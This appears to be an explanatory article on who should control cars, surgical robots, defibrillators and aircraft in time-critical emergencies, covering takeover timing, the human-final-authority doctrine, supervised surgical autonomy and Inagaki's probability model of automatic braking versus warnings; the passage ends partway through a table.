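# Handing control between humans and AI in time-critical physical emergencies

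## What taking over, yielding and overruling mean, and how much time there is

Cars, aircraft, surgical robots and defibrillators can take physical action in an emergency, and there is usually a person nearby who could act too. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked which of the two should act. The question is rarely urgent in ordinary use, because the person has time to switch the machine on or off. It becomes hard when a crash, a haemorrhage or a stopped heart leaves only seconds or minutes, when the person or the machine may not know that anything is wrong, and when either may be mistaken.

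A driver on a motorway is looking at a phone when the traffic ahead stops. The car detects the stationary vehicles by radar and brakes by itself.

In an operating theatre, a surgeon sits at a console and steers robotic arms whose instruments are inside a patient's chest. A colleague at the bedside uses an electric scalpel, the robot registers an abnormal current, and it stops at once. This happened at a Tokyo hospital, where Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, counted two sudden stoppages in 544 operations. (The other one came from an unplugged power cable.)

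A team on a hospital ward is treating a patient whose heart has stopped. The defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm, analyses the heart's electrical signal and displays advice not to shock. The team leader reads the same signal and orders a shock anyway.

### Who has control

The braking car is an example of a takeover, in which one party starts controlling a task that the other was controlling or was expected to control. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, separates errors of omission from errors of commission. In an error of omission, the human fails to do something the situation requires, such as braking. In an error of commission, the human does something the situation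 forbids, such as steering into the next lane while a faster car is coming up from behind.

A car that stopped that lane change would be overruling its driver, which means blocking or replacing an action that the other party is deliberately taking. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) describes two ways to do this. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot prevent this. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes harder to turn, but a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre can still turn it by using more force. Doing so is an override, an input that cancels what the machine is doing.

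Commission cases are also harder to detect. A car only has to compare the road ahead with the state of its brake pedal to detect a missing brake press. To stop a lane change before it begins, the car has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it then wrongly judges the traffic unsafe, it blocks a safe lane change.

Yielding means that the party in control gives it up, either on its own initiative, as the surgical robot did, or on request. The robot was in control only in a limited sense, since the surgeon chose every movement and the robot carried them out. Still, once the arms stop, the people in the room have to manage without them until the robot restarts.

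In the resuscitation, the leader's power to overrule the machine depends on the model of defibrillator. ZOLL's *R Series Operators Manual* (2018) covers a hospital device that displays a "no shock" message but still lets the user deliver a shock. The leader therefore has final authority, the right to have one's decision carried out when human and machine disagree. But the same device applies hard protection when the electrode pads make poor contact with the skin, and will not deliver energy whatever the leader orders. On the portable model in General Electric's *Performing a Rescue* (2007), a qualified rescuer can switch off the automatic analysis by lifting a cover and pressing a button twice, and is then responsible for the decision. By default, the device returns to automatic mode after one shock, or after 30 seconds without one.

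A leader can have good grounds for disagreeing with the algorithm. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the algorithm missed 9 of 85 rhythms that called for a shock. It wrongly advised a shock in only 3 of 1,515 recordings.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses a distinction from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Control is traded when human and computer work on the same task at different times, and shared when they work on it at the same time. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) trades control, because the machine briefly takes over the braking. A steering wheel that pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers shares it. One car can do both, with shared steering and a cruise control that alone controls the speed.

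Trades of control also differ in whether both sides agree to them. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the human can take control unilaterally, but the machine can take control only if both agree. AEB does not fit that rule because it takes over the brakes without the driver's agreement at that moment.

### The steps of a handover

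*When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness to take control back from automation, treats a takeover as a cognitive and physical process that takes time. In an emergency, the process is roughly as follows. One party detects the danger, judges whether it calls for action, and then either alerts the other party or acts alone. An alert has no effect until the other party notices and understands it. Control must then pass to the new controller, who must act. All of this must happen within the time budget, which runs from the first sign of danger, or the request to take over, until it is too late to act.

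Machines shorten the early steps. A radar scans the road continuously, and a computer can classify an obstacle in a fraction of a second. If the machine then acts by itself, it skips the middle steps, because nobody else has to notice, understand or receive anything. If it calls on a person instead, those steps are still needed, and a faster processor doesn't shorten them.

Takeover time is the time a person needs after a request to begin controlling the machine. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measure it up to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its range. Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before that, and studies cited in the paper found that this physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations. The variation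 in takeover time seems to come mostly from how long drivers take to work out what is going on.

A machine cannot shorten the physical steps either. A car needs a certain distance to stop, and the arms of a surgical robot may have to come off the patient before anyone can start chest compressions.

Judgement is the difficult step. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer that waits for more data will misread safe situations less often, and so cause fewer false activations, meaning interventions when there was no emergency. But waiting leaves less time to respond. This is a problem for a system that only warns, because the driver needs time to act on the warning. A system that can brake by itself can wait longer. Inagaki describes one that first tightens the seat belt and sounds a warning, and brakes only if the driver is late to respond.

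### A worked example: braking from 30 metres per second

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 100 m ahead. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.25 m to stop once braking starts. It covers another 30 m for every second of delay before that. If less than 56.25 m remains when braking starts, the car hits the obstacle at √(30² − 2 × 8 × d) m/s, where d is the remaining distance in metres.

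| Delay before braking | Distance covered first | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (machine) | 0.2 × 30 = 6 m | 94 m | stops after 6 + 56.25 = 62.25 m |
| 1.5 s (driver) | 1.5 × 30 = 45 m | 55 m | hits at √(900 − 880) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s |
| 1.7 s (machine warns, driver brakes) | 1.7 × 30 = 51 m | 49 m | hits at √(900 − 784) = √116 ≈ 10.8 m/s |
| 2.7 s (slower driver) | 2.7 × 30 = 81 m | 19 m | hits at √(900 − 304) = √596 ≈ 24.4 m/s |

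The time budget here is (100 − 56.25) ÷ 30, or about 1.46 seconds. The driver who needs 1.5 seconds misses it by a few hundredths of a second and has a minor collision at 16 km/h. The driver who needs 2.7 seconds, close to the 2.72-second average that Liang and colleagues cite for takeovers from automated driving, crashes at 88 km/h with two thirds of the car's original kinetic energy remaining, which may well kill someone.

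The machine could wait another 1.25 seconds to see whether the driver brakes and still stop short of the obstacle. So letting the driver act first does no harm in this example, provided the machine brakes when that time runs out. With the obstacle at 50 m, the machine has less of an advantage. It also hits the obstacle, at 14 m/s, because its braking distance alone is longer than the gap. This also depends on the obstacle being real. If the road ahead is empty, braking this hard risks a collision with the vehicle behind.

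### Emergencies that leave minutes

Many surgical emergencies run far more slowly than those on the motorway, where there is no time to discuss what to do. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 problem reports on robotic hip replacements in a US regulator's database. Delays averaged 17.9 minutes in the reports that mentioned them, and surgeons changed to a manual technique in 13% of all the reports. In Tokyo, the team restarted the robot and carried on after both sudden stoppages. A nurse interviewed for *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* recalled that the robot had restarted after a power failure but might have been unstable. The nurse explained this to the surgeon, who preferred to convert to an open operation.

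A cardiac arrest during robotic surgery falls somewhere in between. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, put six theatre teams through three rounds of simulated arrest, with a manikin attached to a real robot. The average time to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third. The teams began to detach the robot after 18.5 seconds in the first round and after 7.2 in the third, but detaching it took about 30 seconds in every round. Six teams is a small sample, but the result fits the sequence of steps above, with practice speeding up recognition and decision and the hardware setting a minimum time for detachment. Teams that start further above that minimum have more room to improve. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026), in *When seconds matter*, describe a hospital protocol whose drills cut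 detachment from three minutes to 40 seconds.

Acting as fast as possible is not always best for the patient, though. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, polled an international panel, mostly surgeons and their assistants, who agreed on separate procedures depending on how much time there is. If there is time to follow a sequence, the team should leave in place any robotic arm that is holding back a bleed until someone has another way to control it, and all 40 panellists who voted on that point agreed. If the patient's life depends on immediate access, the team should remove the robot as fast as it safely can.

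The resuscitation leader also has a few minutes to act. *Management Decisions* cites an efficacy of 50–70% for shocks within the first three to five minutes. The ZOLL device takes 6 to 12 seconds to analyse the rhythm, so the leader can wait for its advice, look at the trace and decide against it with most of that time left. However, chest compressions have to stop during the analysis because nobody may touch the patient.

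The time available affects what people can decide during an emergency. With a second and a half, there is no time to consult anyone, and the car's designers have already settled who will act. Even a right to override may be of little use. Inagaki thinks it may be unrealistic to expect a driver to notice that an emergency brake is misbehaving, decide to intervene and do so within the few seconds it operates. With several minutes, a person can ask questions, check, refuse and reconsider, and the more likely failure is that the team is slow or unsure who is in charge. The consequences of stopping also differ. A surgical robot that freezes will often leave the patient no worse off for a while, whereas a car that stops steering at 30 m/s will soon leave the road. Time budgets also vary within each field. A torn artery can leave a surgeon only seconds to act, and some driving takeovers are not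 urgent. The scale that Liang and colleagues use rates a time budget of 15 seconds or more as low urgency and one of 8 seconds or less as high.

There are five competing views on who should act. The first is that a human must always keep final authority. The second is that the machine should act whenever the human does not, and the third is that the two should share control or negotiate it as they go. The fourth, familiar from resuscitation, is that authority should go to whoever the team's protocol names. The fifth is that handovers should not be relied on at all, and that every machine should have a safe fallback, a state it can reach without human help, such as a stopped car or a landed aircraft. People who hold these views disagree on four questions: whether a person can take control back in time, how often the machine's emergency interventions are right, who should give way when human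 and machine disagree, and who is responsible when a handover fails.

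## The view that a human must keep final authority, and how surgery applies it

The idea that a person must keep final authority over a machine developed in aviation, where its supporters call it human-centred automation. Billings (1991) set it out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots, after a decade in which airliners had become highly automated and several accidents had involved the way crews and automation worked together. In its shortest form, the principle is that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, credits it to Billings and to David Woods of Ohio State University.

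### The argument from the cockpit

US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings treats this as an axiom and derives a chain of requirements from it. To command a flight, a pilot must be involved in it, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The information must cover the automation too, because automation can fail, and the automation's normal behaviour must be predictable so that the pilot can notice a failure. An aircraft whose automation doesn't show the pilot what it is doing would breach most of these requirements, even if the pilot were formally in command and had an off switch within reach.

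Another argument for human authority is that designers cannot foresee every failure. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the crew steered towards Sioux City with the thrust of the other two engines because the normal controls no longer worked. Billings cites the accident as a failure that nobody had predicted. On this account, people can cope with such events because they can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience. Computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains.

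That claim was about the computers of 1991, and better computers could make it false. Billings gives another reason that would still apply to better computers. Digital systems fail at unpredictable times and in unpredictable ways, so somebody has to be able to carry on without them. Even Inagaki, who rejects the doctrine as a general rule, accepts that designers cannot anticipate every event in a system's lifetime and that operators on the spot have to complete the design.

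In an emergency, the view that a human must keep final authority counts against hard limits, which a pilot cannot override. Billings asks designers not to remove a pilot's power to exceed normal operating limits without "truly compelling reasons". One crew had to bank a wide-body airliner at 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Other pilots had exceeded the legal limits on airframe load, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. A computer that enforced the limits would have prevented those manoeuvres, so Billings prefers soft limits. This evidence is limited, since the report of the 50-degree bank comes from a voluntary scheme to which only surviving crews can contribute. Still, a hard limit that is right on almost every flight can be fatal when a pilot must exceed it to avoid a collision.

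Despite its name, human-centred automation allows a machine to act before the pilot does. Billings accepts that automation must do tasks that are too urgent for people to do well, and wants it to monitor the pilots, who also make mistakes. The pilot must still be able to understand the machine's action and cancel it, and anyone who wants to drop that requirement has to justify doing so.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

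Surgery follows the doctrine more closely than any other field in which robots act on people, and the doctrine suits the conditions of surgery. The operator is a trained professional who is already at work when the emergency begins. Anatomy varies between patients, and complications arise that no designer planned for. Many failures also leave the team minutes to think. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that surgeons remain responsible for the outcome however much of the work the technology does (the discussion of responsibility covers the law behind this).

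In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The human performs every function |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot helps |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The human gives the robot specific tasks and controls it at discrete moments |
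| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The human selects a strategy and the robot performs it |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes decisions while a human supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs the procedure without supervision |

A surgeon can have final authority at every level except the last, but exercises it differently as the level rises. At Level 1 the surgeon decides on and makes each movement. At Level 4 the surgeon can mostly just stop an action that is already under way, and has to notice in time that it should be stopped.

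Jacobs, a professor of surgery, writes in a column that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4. Jacobs names no device on the market at that level, and the column's example of autonomous surgery appears to be a 2025 experiment on gallbladders outside the body. Robots in ordinary use do much less. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) write that current systems work mainly under direct teleoperation, in which the robot's instruments copy the movements a surgeon makes at a console. According to Cho and colleagues, most systems keep the surgeon in control and steady the surgeon's movements, position instruments precisely or limit where an instrument may go. When software recommends a plan, the surgeon still has to turn it into commands for the robot. This is mostly Level 1, although an orthopaedic robot that cuts bone along a planned path would rank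 higher for that step.

Jacobs reports that a surgeon in London used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. The distance did not make the robot more autonomous, because the surgeon was still directing it. But it meant that the person with final authority could not walk over to the patient if the robot failed.

### How a teleoperated robot stops

The da Vinci, the best-known teleoperated robot, took part in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. Its instruments follow the surgeon's hands only while the surgeon's head is in the console's viewer, and they hold still when the surgeon looks up. A clutch pedal also disconnects the hand controls so the surgeon can move them to a more comfortable position without moving anything inside the patient. In normal use, surgeons routinely stop the instruments this way and can resume control in a moment.

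A fault is different because the robot stops on its own. If the fault is recoverable, the team clears it, restores the system and continues. If it is unrecoverable, the team cannot get the robot working again during the operation, and the surgeon has to finish by other means.

Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery*, counted 53 malfunctions in 678 robotic operations at their Japanese hospital. Of these, 47 involved the instruments, mostly damaged cables that staff found after the operation. Only three were system errors. The teams recovered from two and continued with the robot, but the third ended the robotic part of the operation.

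One unrecoverable error in 678 operations suggests that such events are rare, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate well. The rates that Kizaki and colleagues cite from other studies vary too widely to give a better estimate. They range from 0.25% to 8.7%, probably because some studies counted all operations and others only those with a malfunction.

### An emergency conversion, step by step

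In the unrecoverable case, the surgeon was removing a 54-year-old woman's uterus with a da Vinci X. The report came out in August 2026, but the hospital's count runs only to December 2022, so the shutdown probably happened in 2022 or earlier. The surgeon was in their tenth year of practice and had reached their 40th robotic operation. At the start, two of the arms felt strange to handle, but they worked normally after the surgeon removed and replaced the instruments several times.

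The surgeon had removed the uterus and was checking for bleeding when the console stopped working. One instrument was still gripping the ligament that carries the blood vessels of the left ovary. The team phoned the manufacturer and tried several times to restore the system, but could not.

The attending physicians discussed the options and decided to convert to laparoscopy, keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments. They chose this over opening the abdomen because what they had seen inside suggested that they could finish through the existing incisions. The team pressed the emergency stop and used a release kit, a hand tool for opening the jaws of an instrument that no longer responds. After checking that no instrument was holding tissue, they withdrew the instruments, detached the arms and rolled the robot away. The surgeon moved to the patient's left side and the first assistant to the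 right. They put a camera back through the navel and reused two of the other openings.

Switching from the robot to laparoscopy took 26 minutes, and the patient's vital signs stayed stable. The outer layer of her rectum tore by three centimetres while the surgeon was moving it with a grasping instrument, and the team repaired the tear by laparoscopy. She went home without complications. Engineers later traced the shutdown to a communication error inside the console.

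This patient was not bleeding. If she had been, the bedside assistant would have had to control the bleeding at first, because a surgeon at a console is normally not wearing sterile gloves and has to scrub before touching the patient. The assistant can pass suction or a hand-held instrument through one opening of their own. A frozen arm is in the way if it is holding something other than the bleeding vessel. If its jaws are closed on the vessel, it may help, and the panel on emergency undocking would leave it in place at first.

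The teams probably spent most of the 26 minutes trying to get the robot working again and deciding to stop, although Kizaki and colleagues don't break the figure down. Detaching a robot is much quicker, as the simulated cardiac arrests showed, but those teams knew from the start that they had to detach it. In a real shutdown somebody has to decide when to stop troubleshooting, and a hospital could set a time limit in advance, with a much shorter one for a bleeding patient.

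After the shutdown, the Japanese department introduced regular simulation training for conversions. It has not had another conversion since, so nobody can say whether the training works, and Kizaki and colleagues say they don't know whether their response was right. A practical lesson about where to place the openings is easier to accept. The assistant's opening was where the department puts it for ordinary laparoscopy, so the surgeon could use it for a familiar purpose after the robot was removed. The other openings were in unfamiliar places and made the instruments awkward to handle.

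The case also shows that final authority can depend on the ability to operate without the robot. Nobody disputed the surgeon's right to decide, and the robot did not override any decision, but that authority was useful only because someone in the room could operate without it. Kizaki and colleagues point out that beginners in laparoscopy can safely learn robotic surgery, which is part of its appeal, but they conclude that robotic surgeons still need laparoscopic training. Otherwise, a hospital could have surgeons with full authority over a procedure who cannot finish it without the robot.

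Pilots have the same problem. In a discussion reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that airlines expect crews to handle any malfunction by flying manually, yet require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Woods replied that specialists had been pointing out the problem since 1996.

### Research robots that do more

The most autonomous of the recent surgical experiments used a system named SRT-H. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that were outside the body and had not appeared in its training. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

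The system consists of two policies, which are trained programs that choose actions based on what the camera records. Kim and colleagues explain that the high-level policy plans the tasks and the low-level policy generates the paths of the robot's arms. Plain language links the two, so a person can also intervene with words. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that the robot can act on a correction such as "move the left arm a bit to the left" and learn from it. The researchers trained it on videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, with captions describing each task. The robot can also correct itself when a movement goes wrong, for instance by trying again.

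SRT-H carried out only part of a gallbladder removal, the clipping and cutting, which Cosmos counts as 17 tasks. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, identify the duct and the artery, clip them and cut between the clips with scissors. To make the work harder, the researchers changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dyes that altered the look of the tissue, and the robot still succeeded, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Electronics360 notes that the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

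Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but the sample is small. A robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The organs also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Dye can imitate the look of blood, but it does not keep flowing until someone stops it, as a bleed can. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can plan and perform a long surgical step by itself, but it provides little evidence of how the robot would handle an emergency.

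A later, harder test used living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary laparoscopic instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings and let it operate on four other rabbits with a live electric cutting instrument. The policy completed the operation in three of the four.

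Here the surgeon took an active part, telling the robot by keypress which of four phases the operation was in (approaching the appendix to grasp it, lifting it, approaching it to cut, and cutting). The researchers had built software to recognise the phases from video, but it failed with the camera they used in the live operations. They also found that training the policy first on dead rabbits did not change any decisions in the live ones, which is a reason for caution about results from organs outside the body. They do not claim full autonomy. On Yang's scale this looks like Level 2, where the robot performs tasks that a surgeon gives it one at a time.

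The robots that attracted the most attention in 2026 were the least autonomous of the three. In July, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from pigs in two operations. A single humanoid led one operation with a surgeon assisting, and two humanoids completed the other. Surgeons guided the robots, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), so neither operation was autonomous, and the question of authority is much the same as for any other teleoperated robot. The team demonstrated a smaller machine that fits where a human assistant would stand and might one day work on a ship or in a village.

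Robots that only assist the surgeon are also some way from routine use. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of autonomous assistants, about 70% of them on steering the camera. Most evaluations used artificial models of the body, and the rest used simulations or organs removed from the body. The lead surgeon kept overall control of the procedure.

### Whether a supervising surgeon can step in

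All of these arrangements except plain teleoperation rely on a surgeon to notice a mistake and stop it. In the rabbit experiments, the controller limited the instruments to 50 mm per second. If a surgeon needs one second to notice a wrong movement and press a button, an instrument at that speed travels 50 mm first. To keep the error within 2 mm, the surgeon would have to react in 0.04 seconds, which no human can do. The arm also took 0.085 seconds to begin responding to a movement command, enough time for an instrument to travel about 4 mm. A robot supervised this way would have to slow to 2 mm per second near anything delicate, or rely on another protection, such as a boundary that the instrument cannot cross.

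Noticing the mistake may be harder than reacting to it. A spine robot has to align X-ray images from the operating theatre with the three-dimensional scan the surgeon used to plan the operation. If the alignment is wrong, the robot will carry out the plan in the wrong place. Cho and colleagues had earlier tested whether people could judge the alignment from images on a screen. The participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking. An automatic check that Varnavas and colleagues published in 2015 was not fully reliable either, failing in more than 6% of cases even in the application it was built for. A surgeon with the authority to stop the robot may therefore have no reliable way to tell when to use it.

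Human intervention made matters worse in a 1985 aviation emergency. An engine failed on a Boeing 747 flying at 41,000 feet near San Francisco, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate for the pull to one side. It gave no explicit warning of how much it was correcting, and the pilots, who were watching the airspeed fall, missed several clearly visible indications that it was at its limits, as Billings notes. When the captain switched the autopilot off to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. According to Inagaki, the pilots had lost track of what the automation was doing.

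Defenders of the doctrine can fairly say that this aircraft fell short of it, because the pilots had to discover the autopilot's difficulties for themselves. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, suggest that such accidents may be breakdowns in coordination between people and automation, which neither "human error" nor "too much automation" describes well. That seems right for the 747. It also makes the doctrine much harder to follow, because giving the pilot an off switch meets only the easiest of its requirements.

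Inagaki's objection is more fundamental, because it applies even to a well-informed pilot. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a certain speed, known as V1, and continue the take-off if it is above that speed. Inagaki proved within a mathematical model that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. The proof is limited by how well the model matches reality, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. If a person needs more time to decide than the emergency allows, insisting on their authority means that nobody decides in time.

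This objection usually doesn't apply to surgery, which is slower, except when an artery tears. Another problem is that stopping the robot may not make the patient safe. If SRT-H stopped after placing its clips but before cutting, the gallbladder would be in much the same state as before, and a surgeon could finish later. A robot that stopped just after cutting an artery by mistake would leave the patient bleeding, with instruments blocking the way. Whether a stop is safe depends on the step the robot has reached and how quickly someone can take its place, which took 26 minutes in the Japanese case.

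*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) also warns that a surgeon who acts as the sole decision-maker can cause a catastrophe by ignoring colleagues' concerns. It describes an opposite danger with AI, which may leave a team unsure who is in charge once a model is making some of the decisions. Human-centred automation addresses that uncertainty by naming a human commander. It helps less when a surgeon ignores colleagues, because a rule that puts humans above machines does not settle a disagreement between a surgeon and a nurse who has spotted a problem.

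### The case for supervised autonomy

Supporters of supervised autonomy accept much of this and conclude that surgeons need better ways to supervise. Cho and colleagues argue that oversight should make greater autonomy possible, and that researchers have neglected it while working on the robots' abilities. They discuss displays that show where in the body the alignment is trustworthy, simulations that preview a movement before the robot makes it, and controllers that hand back control as the software becomes less certain. Each would give the surgeon earlier warning. However, much of the work on explaining an AI system's decisions to surgeons is still conceptual, and a display of uncertainty is useful only if it shows high uncertainty where the software is likely to be wrong.

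The rabbit experiments controlled the most dangerous step more directly. The robot could switch on its electric cutting instrument only if five conditions held at once: the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy requested the current twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's safety switch permitted it. A surgeon could therefore prevent a cut by withholding permission, without having to react quickly. Billings raised a similar idea for aircraft, called management by consent, in which the automation waits for the pilot's agreement, whereas under management by exception it goes ahead unless the pilot objects.

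Requiring the surgeon's consent suits surgery well because many irreversible steps are predictable. The surgeon knows in advance that the robot will have to cut, and can look before approving it. Consent helps less with an unplanned movement or a torn vessel, because the surgeon has no request to refuse. A surgeon who has approved several hundred correct requests may also stop looking closely at new ones.

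Supporters also want to introduce autonomy gradually. Jeff Jopling, a surgeon who worked on SRT-H, told New Atlas that trainee surgeons often master different parts of an operation at different rates, and that developers could build autonomous robots in the same piecemeal way. A hospital could then let a robot do the steps at which it has proved reliable and leave the rest to the surgeon. This would also keep the surgeon in practice, provided that the surgeon's share includes the skills needed when the robot fails. It may not, because the steps that are easy to automate may be the ones on which trainees now learn.

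A more radical answer is to reverse the roles. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the pilot flies while the automation monitors the flight and intervenes when needed. The pilot stays in practice and does not have to work out what an autopilot has been doing before taking over from it. A surgeon could likewise operate by hand while software checks whether an instrument is about to cut the wrong duct. But a machine that waits for permission cannot help a pilot or surgeon who has not noticed the danger, so this arrangement works only if the machine sometimes acts without being asked.

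## The view that a machine should act when a human does not

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a machine sometimes has to take control without being asked. They point out that a driver may not see the car ahead slowing down, may see it but misread what it means, or may understand it but misjudge what will happen next. A driver who gets all of this right can still run out of time to act, and then gains nothing from having final authority, like the pilot close to V1.

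Their proposal covers intervention only in omission and commission cases. Actions that the situation permits but does not require, which make up most of driving, stay with the driver. They concede that whether the computer should intervene would be an almost trivial question if computers never misjudged the road. So they built a probability model of a computer that sometimes does, and used it to work out whether the computer should still act.

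### Warning or braking when the driver does nothing

When the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react, the computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. It decides to act in two steps, and it can get either one wrong. It first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe and then, only if the traffic looks unsafe, checks whether the driver is already braking.

In the model's notation, U means the situation is unsafe, S that it is safe, A that the driver is acting and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks show the computer's reading, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer reads an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it reads an inactive driver as inactive.

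A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. The probability of all three is their product:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts|warning)

Automatic braking does not need the driver, so the last factor drops out:

P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

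A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the extra factor can only lower the product. Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, however good or bad the sensors are. The algebra is hard to dispute, and the disagreements are about false activations and what the equations leave out.

The model covers two kinds of mistaken intervention. If the driver is already braking and the computer fails to detect it, the car brakes a little harder than the driver expected. This should be rare, because a car can easily detect pressure on its brake pedal. If the road is safe and the computer classifies it as unsafe, the car intervenes unnecessarily. The probability of this is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the car warns or brakes, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while a needless emergency stop may get the car hit from behind.

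### What the independence assumption hides

Inagaki and Sheridan state that the multiplication assumes the computer's two functions fail independently, so misreading the road makes it neither more nor less likely to misread the driver. This assumption is reasonable for braking, since a pedal sensor has little in common with a radar.

But the equations also hold only if P("U"|U) is the same whether or not the driver is braking, which is a less safe assumption. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same time. Suppose a computer detects 95% of dangers on average, but only 70% in the bad light in which drivers most often fail to brake. If its check on the driver is 99% reliable, automatic braking would prevent 0.70 × 0.99, or 69%, of the accidents that failing to brake in that light would cause. Using the average detection rate would give 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%.

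A response rate measured on alert drivers will also overstate how well a warning works, because sleeping drivers are more likely to miss the danger and need the warning, but less likely to react to it. A car that could tell whether its driver was asleep might use that to choose between warning and braking. However, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki note in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop* that existing systems for detecting drowsiness tend to be unreliable.

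Braking still ranks above a warning even if all the failures occur together, because it needs fewer things to go right. But the model would then overestimate how many accidents either would prevent. The estimate is also too high because the model counts every correct activation as an accident avoided. In the earlier example, the car travelling at 30 m/s hit an obstacle 50 metres away even though the machine reacted almost at once.

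### Putting a cost on false activations

Inagaki and Sheridan do not quantify how bad these outcomes are. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the trade-off works. The numbers are not estimates for any real car.

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers, its check on the driver is 99% reliable, and drivers act on 60% of warnings. One moment in a million is dangerous, and the computer misreads one safe moment in 100,000 as dangerous. To keep things simple, the driver is not braking in any of these moments. Over a billion moments:

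1. There are 1,000 dangerous moments, and the computer responds correctly in 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 941 of them. Automatic braking prevents that many accidents, or 94%.
2. A warning prevents 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 564 accidents, or 56%.
3. The other moments, almost a billion, are safe. The computer misreads 10,000 of them and intervenes in 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900.
4. There are therefore 9,900 ÷ 941 ≈ 10.5 false activations for each true one.
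5. Braking instead of warning prevents 941 − 564 ≈ 376 more accidents (before rounding), and the price is 9,900 needless emergency stops in place of 9,900 needless warnings.
6. Braking is the better choice if 376 crashes cost more than the extra harm of 9,900 false activations, which means that a crash must cost more than 9,900 ÷ 376 ≈ 26 times that extra harm.

The "extra harm" is the average harm of a needless stop minus the annoyance of a needless warning. If we count only rear-end collisions, and assume they are about as bad as the crashes the system prevents, braking is the better choice as long as fewer than one in 26 needless stops causes one. So a system that is wrong ten times out of eleven could still be worth having. This follows from how rare and how harmful crashes are.

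The result is sensitive to how drivers respond to warnings. The next table changes that number and leaves the others alone.

| Share of warnings that drivers act on | Accidents a warning prevents | Extra accidents braking prevents | A crash must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 941 | 10.5 times the extra harm |
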